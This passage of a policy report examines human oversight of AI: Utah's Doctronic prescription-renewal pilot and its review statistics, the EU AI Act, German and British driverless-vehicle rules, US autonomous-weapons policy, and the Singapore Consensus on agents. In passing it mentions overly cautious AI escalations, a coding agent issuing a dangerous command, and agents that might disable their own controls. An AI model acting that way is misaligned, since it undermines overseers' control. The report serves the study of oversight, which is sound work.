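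#### Later evidence

In *Validation of Automated Screening for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy With an Autonomous Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence System in a Spanish Population*, Shah, Clarida and colleagues (2021) ran the software on stored photographs of 2,680 people from a Spanish screening programme. The software flagged all 111 people whom ophthalmologists judged to need a referral, but its specificity was only about 82%, so it also made some 467 false referrals, or about four for every correct one.

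In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf and colleagues (2024) report a randomised trial that tested whether offering an AI examination at the diabetes clinic gets more patients examined. The 164 participants were aged 8 to 21, younger than the FDA's authorisation covers. Everyone offered the AI examination completed it, while 22% of those referred to an eye doctor in the usual way were examined within six months. Comparisons of the software with a specialist should therefore count the patients who never see the specialist. But only 16 of the 25 patients with an abnormal AI result went on to see an eye doctor, so even a correct result did not help the other nine.

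### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Doctronic is a New York company that offers an AI health assistant and video visits with doctors. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes their pilot as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions. Utah has an office that can suspend particular rules for a company for a limited period. For the pilot, the state's licensing division promised not to enforce the laws that reserve prescribing for licensed people.

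The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which bears signatures from October 2025 despite being titled a draft, sets out how prescription renewals work. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The software checks a database of dispensed prescriptions, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health. If everything fits the guidelines, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug or change a dose.

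Unclear cases go to a doctor, and the patient or the pharmacist can ask for one at any point. Another language model reviews every conversation.

#### Which drugs

The contract lists 192 drugs. Some are as mild as vitamin E and melatonin, but others are antidepressants, contraceptives, diabetes drugs and anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots and can cause dangerous bleeding. The list excludes controlled substances and injections.

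In May 2026, the state responded to critics who wanted the system to consult patients' full medical records. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommends encouraging access to records but not requiring it, partly because its drug list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory tests. But it also proposes that patients have current laboratory results on file before the system releases apixaban, an anticoagulant, and a recent blood test before it releases chlorthalidone, a diuretic. Both drugs were on the list, so the proposed safeguards, though sensible, undercut the claim that the list already excluded the drugs for which records matter most.

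#### When a doctor reviews

The contract withdraws the doctor in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Doctor's review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals |

A human is in the loop in phase one, but from phase two on the system has no operator. The pharmacist can see that an AI system issued the renewal, and is then the last person who can stop the renewal.

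The contract calls for doctors to review prescriptions for 250 patients in total, and *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, interprets it the same way. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, instead reports that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The drug list has nine classes, so that would mean 2,250 reviews. With 250 patients and 192 drugs, some drugs may get no review before doctors stop checking prescriptions in advance.

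The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) promises that phase one will not end at 250 patients unless the system has shown "consistent safety". But the contract lists only what to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the software, and sets no pass mark for any measure. The makers of IDx-DR, by contrast, had to state their pass marks before the trial began.

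### What 250 clean reviews can prove

Suppose that doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious error. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a rare error may simply not have come up. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 250 independent renewals is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 250 times. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^250 = 0.05

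p = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) = about 0.012, or 1.2%

Dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of the upper limit on the serious error rate. The clean record is hard to reconcile with a rate above 1.2% but compatible with any rate below that. At 1.2%, the system would make 1,200 serious errors a year if it went on to handle 100,000 renewals annually.

| Renewals reviewed, none with a serious error | 95% upper bound |
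|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The top row matters for individual drugs. If only ten of the first 250 patients took one of the list's five anticoagulant and antiplatelet drugs, their clean record would provide almost no evidence about that class. Reviewing 250 patients per class would have given each class the 1.2% bound, which is presumably why the reported figure seemed reassuring.

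The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble the early ones in their drugs and illnesses, and that one patient's renewals do not all share the same mistake. It further assumes that the reviewing doctor recognises every serious error, although she works mainly from information the software has gathered. If doctors recognise only half of these errors, the bound doubles to 2.4%.

The software must also stay the same, but the contract provides for regular updates and for outcomes to feed into the AI's training. The contract's patient count does not restart after an update. Adam Oskowitz, a founder of Doctronic, has said that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes commentary by Michelle Mello of Stanford, who warns of "scope creep", in which vendors change an accepted product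 without the scrutiny it first received.

This kind of review will miss some harms even if every assumption holds. An error that kills one patient in 10,000 has a 97.5% chance of causing no deaths among 250 patients, and an 88% chance of causing none among 1,250. Renewing a diuretic may look correct on the day even if the drug is slowly upsetting the patient's blood chemistry. The sampling in phase three helps only with frequent errors. If the system made ten serious errors in a month, a 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time.

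Withdrawing the doctor in stages is still better than removing them on the first day. Phase one can expose common faults while a person can still stop them. Phase two can tighten the bound fivefold, but any error then reaches a patient before anyone can stop it.

### The first five months

Utah published results from the pilot in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information on the rest, which then went to a second doctor. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two approved. Doctors judged 31% of the system's escalations overly cautious.

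At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals. The first doctor would hold back about 65 of them, and neither doctor would approve about 22 on the information gathered. In phase three, those 22 would go straight to the pharmacy unless a pharmacist objected. A doctor might withhold approval because they want another blood test, not because they found a dangerous error, and according to the state's slides for the medical board (State of Utah), clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. But counting a case as sound if either doctor approves is a generous standard.

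Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, and the company rated the disagreements for risk. It rated none above "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, and nobody had reported a serious safety incident by the spring. An independent evaluation has since begun, which is needed because a company's doctors have an interest in its software passing.

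### The case for taking the doctor out

All but five of Utah's counties lack primary care physicians in at least part of their area, and the state's memo cites an estimate that 22% of adults have no primary care provider. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), an Intermountain Health executive says that up to 40% of today's providers may have retired by 2035. A patient whose prescription has run out can wait weeks for a first appointment. The software could respond within minutes, even at night, and in several languages.

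The usual estimate is that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, including being unable to afford it. Faster renewal can therefore prevent only some of these deaths.

Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, compared with $39 for a video visit. The $4 price is a poor guide to the eventual cost, because in phase one the company still has to pay a doctor to review every case. The state concedes it has no robust evidence of benefit yet.

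The best argument for the pilot may be consistency, since every patient gets the same list of questions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes clinics where a covering clinician works through a queue of refill requests with little review of each one, though it acknowledges that good national data are lacking. If that is right, the pilot would often replace a tired clinician who approves requests almost automatically, like the programmers who accept nearly every prompt from a coding agent.

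### What the medical bodies object to

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, warns that AI without a physician's input poses "serious risks to patients and physicians alike". Doctors' groups argue that a routine renewal can reveal a new problem. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash. A clinician then has to work out whether the drug is the cause. Doctronic says its software screens for side effects at every renewal and escalates anything doubtful. This screening relies on what the patient types in, so it misses unreported symptoms that a doctor would notice in person.

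Doctronic also cites a study in which its AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. The company's staff took part in that study, and planning urgent-care treatment is a different task from judging whether a prescription written five years ago still suits a patient's kidney function.

The state's strongest reply is that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone, and that telehealth doctors often renew prescriptions for strangers. The state concedes in its memo that this is "not a complete defense". A pharmacist talks to the patient in person, and a long medical history matters most in chronic illness.

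Critics also fear that people with addictions will trick the system. The ban on controlled substances removes much of that danger. Outside testers found weaknesses when they attacked the software, but the state judges that its safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, saying that a doctor was still approving every renewal. It also pointed out that it had consulted other medical specialists, and it invited the board to examine the data. The state's reasoning was reasonable for phase one but does not address the objection to phase three. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

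Liability is the other problem. Each renewal carries the name of a Doctronic clinician who may never have dealt with the patient, and the state has agreed not to discipline clinicians merely for lending their names. Patients keep their right to sue, but Doctronic declared in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Doctronic also has malpractice insurance, which holds the AI to a physician's standard, according to Becker's Hospital Review. In May the state proposed deleting the disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals, and its slides list clearer liability terms among the pilot's improvements.

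### Where the pilot stands

In August, seven months after the announcement, a doctor was still approving every AI prescription renewal because the pilot was in phase one, despite headlines about AI renewing prescriptions without a doctor. The contract requires doctors to review all 1,000 patients in phase two, but Fierce Healthcare describes that phase as a check of 10% of cases. The state can amend the plan in writing, and a 10% check would be a much weaker test. If doctors reviewed only 100 of the 1,000 cases and found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate from that phase would be about 3%.

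The 12-month contract was due to end in late October unless the state granted the one extension it allows. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported on 4 November that the state had kept the programme and dropped two drugs. The May memo had proposed removing flecainide, one of the riskier drugs, which treats irregular heartbeats. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), so Doctronic has not had to pass the kind of trial that IDx-DR did.

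Utah has approved three more pilots. August AI will renew prescriptions and Expect Fitness will draw up pelvic-floor exercise plans. Both need written permission before they reduce human review. Nolla Health's app goes further than Doctronic's because it chooses new treatments, though only from eight topical acne medicines. A doctor checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, the next 400 in weekly reviews afterwards, and then at least 10% each month. Nolla met with the licensing board before it started, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

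## Laws that say who must oversee

Utah negotiated its review schedule with one company for one use. A general law has to give somebody the overseer's job before anyone knows which systems that person will face. Four rules do this in different ways:

| Rule | Who is responsible for oversight | When a person has to act | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The provider makes oversight possible, and the deployer assigns people to it | As often as the risk and the instructions require | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
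| German Road Traffic Act | The vehicle's keeper and a technical supervisor | When the vehicle signals a need | In force since July 2021 |
| British Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A licensed company | When a problem arises on a journey | Law since May 2024, with full implementation planned for late 2027 |
| US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 | Commanders, weapon operators and senior officials | Often before launch | In force, with the latest revision in January 2023 |

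### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility between a provider, which develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. (The Act also uses "operator", as a collective word for providers, deployers, importers and others, none of whom need be watching anything.)

Articles 14 and 26 cover only high-risk systems. These include AI for recruitment, credit checks, education and border control, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that handles invoices, or one that fixes an online shop's code, would normally fall outside both articles.

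#### Article 14: what the provider must make possible

A provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. They must enable the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

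- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

Article 14 covers much of what Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer, since it gives the overseer both knowledge and power. It covers the overseer's state of mind less fully. A provider can display a warning about automation bias on the screen, but people who know about the bias still get bored, and the article does not require the overseer to want to find faults.

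A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example from camera footage. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. Suppose a system at a stadium wrongly matches 100 visitors to a list of banned fans, and each checker wrongly confirms 20 of the matches. Both will confirm only about four if they make their mistakes independently, but close to 20 if the same look-alikes fool them both. A second checker who sees the first one's answer may repeat the same mistakes and so add little.

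The two-person check is the only part of Article 14 that requires people to confirm every action before it is taken. EU or national lawmakers can waive it for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate. This exception is significant because a false match in those settings can lead to someone being detained.

#### Article 26: whom the deployer must assign

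The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

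"Support" presumably includes time, so a deployer that gave a reviewer ten seconds for each difficult case would be breaking the rule. But neither article sets a maximum number of cases per person.

Neither article places a duty on the overseer personally. If a recruiter misses a fault because her employer never trained her, the employer, not the recruiter, has breached Article 26. Under this law, it is therefore harder to make her what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a system's failure despite having little control over it.

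#### Does anyone have to watch continuously?

The two articles do not require continuous watching. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system for as long as it is in use, but does not set how often they must check it. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. A weekly review might therefore be enough for one system and far too little for another. If a system can do serious harm within seconds, a stop button is useless unless someone is beside it. The requirement to match oversight to risk would then favour a person on the loop, or a system that can stop itself.

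The provider's instructions therefore strongly affect how closely anyone watches the system. A provider selling a labour-saving product has a reason to recommend light supervision, while one worried about blame has a reason to demand more vigilance than any employee could sustain.

Inspectors also lack a clear way to tell good oversight from bad. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there are no clear standards for when oversight is effective, or for when overseers understand a system's limits well enough. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has a guide to Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*, and the Commission must issue guidelines on both articles. But the first official technical standard under the Act covers providers' quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), and gives no presumption of compliance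 with Article 14.

#### The new dates and the gaps

The first of these duties were due to apply in August 2026. A month earlier, the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates will not move automatically if the standards are late again.

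Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If a hiring tool went on sale in November 2027 and its design stayed much the same, a private employer could use it for years without having to assign an overseer under the Act. Providers that update their systems every few months will probably lose the exemption sooner.

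The Act also exempts most research and testing done before a system reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A European laboratory that tested an unreleased model in isolation, as OpenAI meant to do in July, would probably not need an overseer under Article 14.

### Who does what when software ranks job applicants

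According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the Commission's draft guidelines count tools that score, rank or shortlist job applicants as high-risk. These would include software that a logistics company uses to rank 400 applicants for a warehouse manager job.

The company cannot avoid this by letting a recruiter make the final decision. Freshfields says that human involvement is a duty for systems already classed as high-risk and does not exempt a system from that category. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) adds that the main consideration is how much the system actually influences the decision. The consultation on the guidelines closed in July 2026, but the guidelines were still a draft in November.

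| Who | Before the software ranks anyone | Once it is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Software company (provider) | Explains the software's limits, and builds in ways to override and stop it or tells the employer what to do instead | Receives the employer's reports of risks and serious incidents |
| Logistics company (deployer) | Chooses and trains recruiters, and gives them the authority to reject a ranking | Tells applicants about the software, monitors it, keeps logs, and suspends it if it endangers people's rights |
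| Recruiter (overseer) | Learns what the software cannot judge | Interprets the ranking, and overrides it or stops the software if necessary |
| Applicant | Has no oversight role | Can ask for an explanation of a decision that seriously affects her |

The recruiter can override the ranking of any candidate whose file she opens, but she may never see the people the software has ranked most unfairly. If she reads only the top 20 of 400 files, she will miss a good candidate ranked 250th. Reading all 400 at three minutes each would take 20 hours, and the company would save little by using the software.

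A compromise is to read the top 20 files and another 20 picked at random from the remaining 380, which takes two hours. If the software has ranked 19 good candidates too low, the random 20 will include at least one of them about 65% of the time. This is a reasonable check for a fault that affects 5% of the lower-ranked applicants, but a poor one for a fault that affects one or two people.

Some unfairness, such as a lower average rank for people who have taken time off to raise children, does not show in any single file, so the company needs someone to compare the results of many rankings, perhaps once a month. Neither check requires a person to watch the software while it sorts.

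An agent that also sent the rejection letters would need more supervision. The company could hold each letter for two days to give the recruiter time to reverse the ranking before the applicant takes another job. But Article 26 lets the company decide how to organise oversight, so it can assign the task to a recruiter whose manager wants the vacancy filled by Friday. Sterz and colleagues describe this conflict of interest.

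### Germany's technical supervisor

The AI Act leaves most of the requirements for driverless cars to vehicle law, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly. Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed cars without drivers since July 2021, in areas that the authorities have approved. The car's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must make sure that a technical supervisor is available, an individual who can switch off the autonomous driving function and approve manoeuvres remotely.

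The supervisor does not have to watch the car continuously, because the main duties begin when the car sends a signal. If a parked van blocks the lane and the car can pass only by crossing a solid line, the car must put itself in a minimal risk condition, propose a manoeuvre and send enough data for the supervisor to judge it. The supervisor must approve the manoeuvre if the data are sufficient and the manoeuvre would not endanger anyone. The supervisor must also switch off the driving function at once when the car signals that this is necessary, and contact the passengers after the car has stopped in a minimal risk condition.

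The supervisor's role under German law resembles that of Waymo's remote assistants, except that the law gives the individual supervisor legal duties. It has the same weakness, since a car sends no signal when its software is wrong but has high confidence. The law requires the car to reject any manoeuvre that would endanger people, but that might not have helped with the school bus in Austin, where the software had low confidence.

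The Road Traffic Act sets no maximum number of cars per supervisor. A company would not break the law just by having as many cars per assistant as Waymo does, but it would if nobody was free to respond when a car needed help.

### Britain's licensed operator

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for oversight when a self-driving car travels without a "user in charge", a person who can take over when the car signals them to. This company, a licensed operator, has general responsibility for detecting problems and responding to them. The authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the car drives, although one company may hold both roles.

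Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving. The law therefore does not expect the licensed operator's staff to act as remote safety drivers. Uber's test car in Tempe would presumably not have counted as autonomous, because Uber had put a person behind the wheel to intervene.

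A duty to detect problems is broader than a duty to answer signals, because the operator has to find out that a car is blocking a fire engine even if the car has not sent a request for help, perhaps through automated monitors or calls from the fire service. Putting the duty on a company also makes sense for problems that no individual can solve. A German supervisor with 200 requests waiting cannot hire more colleagues, but a British regulator could attach staffing conditions to a company's licence. The company could lose that licence after a failure like the one in San Francisco.

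How well this works depends on detailed rules that ministers must make under the Act. In June 2025, the government said it expected to allow small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and to implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027.

### Human judgement before a weapon is launched

In the United States, Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it permits such weapons if they pass its reviews. The directive does not require a human to control the weapon or approve each strike, though people often think it does.

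The judgement can therefore come before launch. A commander might conclude that enemy warships are the only large vessels in a stretch of sea, then launch a weapon that searches the area for two hours and chooses its own target. She has judged how, when, where and why to use force, though nobody may be watching when the weapon strikes. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon.

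The directive limits this freedom. Designers must build the weapon to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended and, if it can't, to break off or ask for further instructions. Operators need training and a display they can readily understand. The department must test the weapon under realistic conditions and repeat the tests if machine learning changes how it operates, a safeguard that Utah's contract with Doctronic lacks. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development starts and again before the armed forces receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when there is an urgent military need, but a recent law requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver.

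Before launch, a commander can judge only from what they know at that moment. If a ferry enters the area an hour later, the weapon has to recognise it without help. The 2023 revision, which was still in force in spring 2026, also calls for the ability to deactivate AI systems that behave in unintended ways, but that helps only if a person or a program detects the behaviour in time. The directive is a department policy, not a statute, so the department can rewrite it as long as it notifies Congress within 30 days.

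### Green's case against relying on overseers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 policies and argues that many laws require oversight that people cannot provide. Some policies restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Others stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, or require the human contribution to be "meaningful".

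Green found little evidence that any of these approaches works. A law that requires "meaningful" oversight does not give officials the skills to provide it. In experiments, people follow algorithms when they should not, override them at the wrong times, and judge their accuracy poorly.

He also argues that a failed safeguard can be worse than none, because it makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can answer doubts about its software by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If the software then harms someone, the official may take the blame instead of the people who built or bought it. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider a commercial program's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending, even though the company kept its formula secret. The court relied partly on the judge's freedom to disagree with the score, but it is hard for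 a judge to tell whether a score is wrong without knowing how it was calculated.

Green would replace reliance on individual overseers with "institutional oversight." Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public would then review the case through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

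Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command from a coding agent, which supports Green's first point. His proposal would require an agency to collect and publish results like that, and the agency could then hardly present approval prompts as its main safeguard.

#### Replies to Green

The EU has arguably avoided the worst version of the problem. Under the draft guidelines, adding a recruiter does not exempt a ranking tool from the rules for high-risk AI. Article 14 is also only one of several requirements, and it particularly addresses risks that remain after a provider has met the others. But the Act does not clearly require anyone to test whether real recruiters catch the software's mistakes, whereas Green's proposal would require such tests.

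Sterz and colleagues found studies in which people did catch a system's errors, which suggests that oversight works in some conditions. A forum post, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, goes further than Green and claims there is "no evidence that it actually works", which is too strong given those studies. A law should make organisations show they have created the conditions in which oversight works.

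Another reply is that approval in advance cannot correct individual mistakes. A ranking tool that passes a public review can still rank an applicant unfairly later, and someone needs the power to correct that. Green's proposal allows for such a person, and would only stop an agency from using that person's oversight as an excuse to adopt a bad tool.

Institutions can also fail, since a committee may approve a long document without reading it closely, much as a programmer approves a prompt. Johann Laux, a legal scholar, assumes that overseers may be incompetent or have bad motives, so he proposes rules such as limited terms, collective decisions and duties to give reasons. This seems a useful addition to Green's approach because it applies the same suspicion to the reviewers.

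Green's argument is hardest to apply to private companies, because he wrote about governments, which answer to voters. Few people would want a public vote on a logistics company's hiring software. A regulator could demand the same evidence from the company, as the US Food and Drug Administration did from the makers of IDx-DR, but few regulators have the staff to do this for every hiring tool.

### The Singapore Consensus and decisions at defined points

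Agents make Green's first problem worse, because a single task can involve hundreds of actions. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, starts from the premise that people cannot approve every action. More than 100 people from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies contributed to the Consensus, which is not a law. Its companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents.

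The principle on human oversight calls for "structured human decisions at defined intervention points". Where these points fall depends on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Between these points, people can watch the agent, review its work in batches or use AI to help them oversee it.

Bengio and colleagues cite guidance from Singapore's government that names four triggers for human approval. For a coding agent that works on an online shop, they might be:

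- a high-stakes decision, such as changing how the shop takes payments;
- an irreversible action, such as deleting customers' records;
- unusual behaviour, such as suddenly opening hundreds of unrelated files;
- a boundary that the user has set, such as a folder the agent must not touch.

If five of the agent's 1,000 actions match one of the four triggers, the programmer could spend two minutes on each and finish in ten minutes, instead of reading prompts for 2.8 hours. The list of triggers has to be right, because a harmful action that matches none of them goes ahead unless someone or something else catches it.

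An agent can also require continuous watching at defined points. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to actively supervise it on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

#### How this differs from Anthropic's objection

Anthropic also opposes rules requiring a person to approve every action, partly on the basis of its own study of usage data. The Consensus cites the same data as a sign that oversight changes form as users gain experience. The Consensus and Anthropic's study are not fully independent, since Gabriel Nicholas of Anthropic is listed as a contributor to the former and an author of the latter.

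Anthropic's position and the Consensus principle still differ on what should replace approval. Anthropic's objection concerns what the law should not require, while the Consensus principle keeps some mandatory stops. A mandatory stop before any permanent deletion would catch cases where auto mode's classifier misjudges the user's consent, provided the programmer reads the prompt. A few mandatory stops therefore seem worth the interruption.

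Both positions are compatible with the AI Act. Article 14 does not require approval before each action, apart from the two-person check on biometric matches, so Anthropic is arguing against a rule the EU has not adopted.

The more doubtful part of the principle is graduated autonomy, Bengio and colleagues' term for relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is sensible if the evidence of reliability is good. But a clean record can hide rare errors, as with Utah's 250 patients, and one version's record may be weak evidence of how the next will behave.

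Between the defined points, an agent may also work for long stretches without asking anyone. The Consensus therefore has a separate principle on interruption, which says people must be able to pause, redirect or stop an agent at any time, and to reverse its actions. Developers should build the controls outside the agent's reasoning so that it cannot disable them. An employer using a high-risk agent could meet much of Article 14 this way, but would still have to choose someone to use the controls and give that person enough time to do so.
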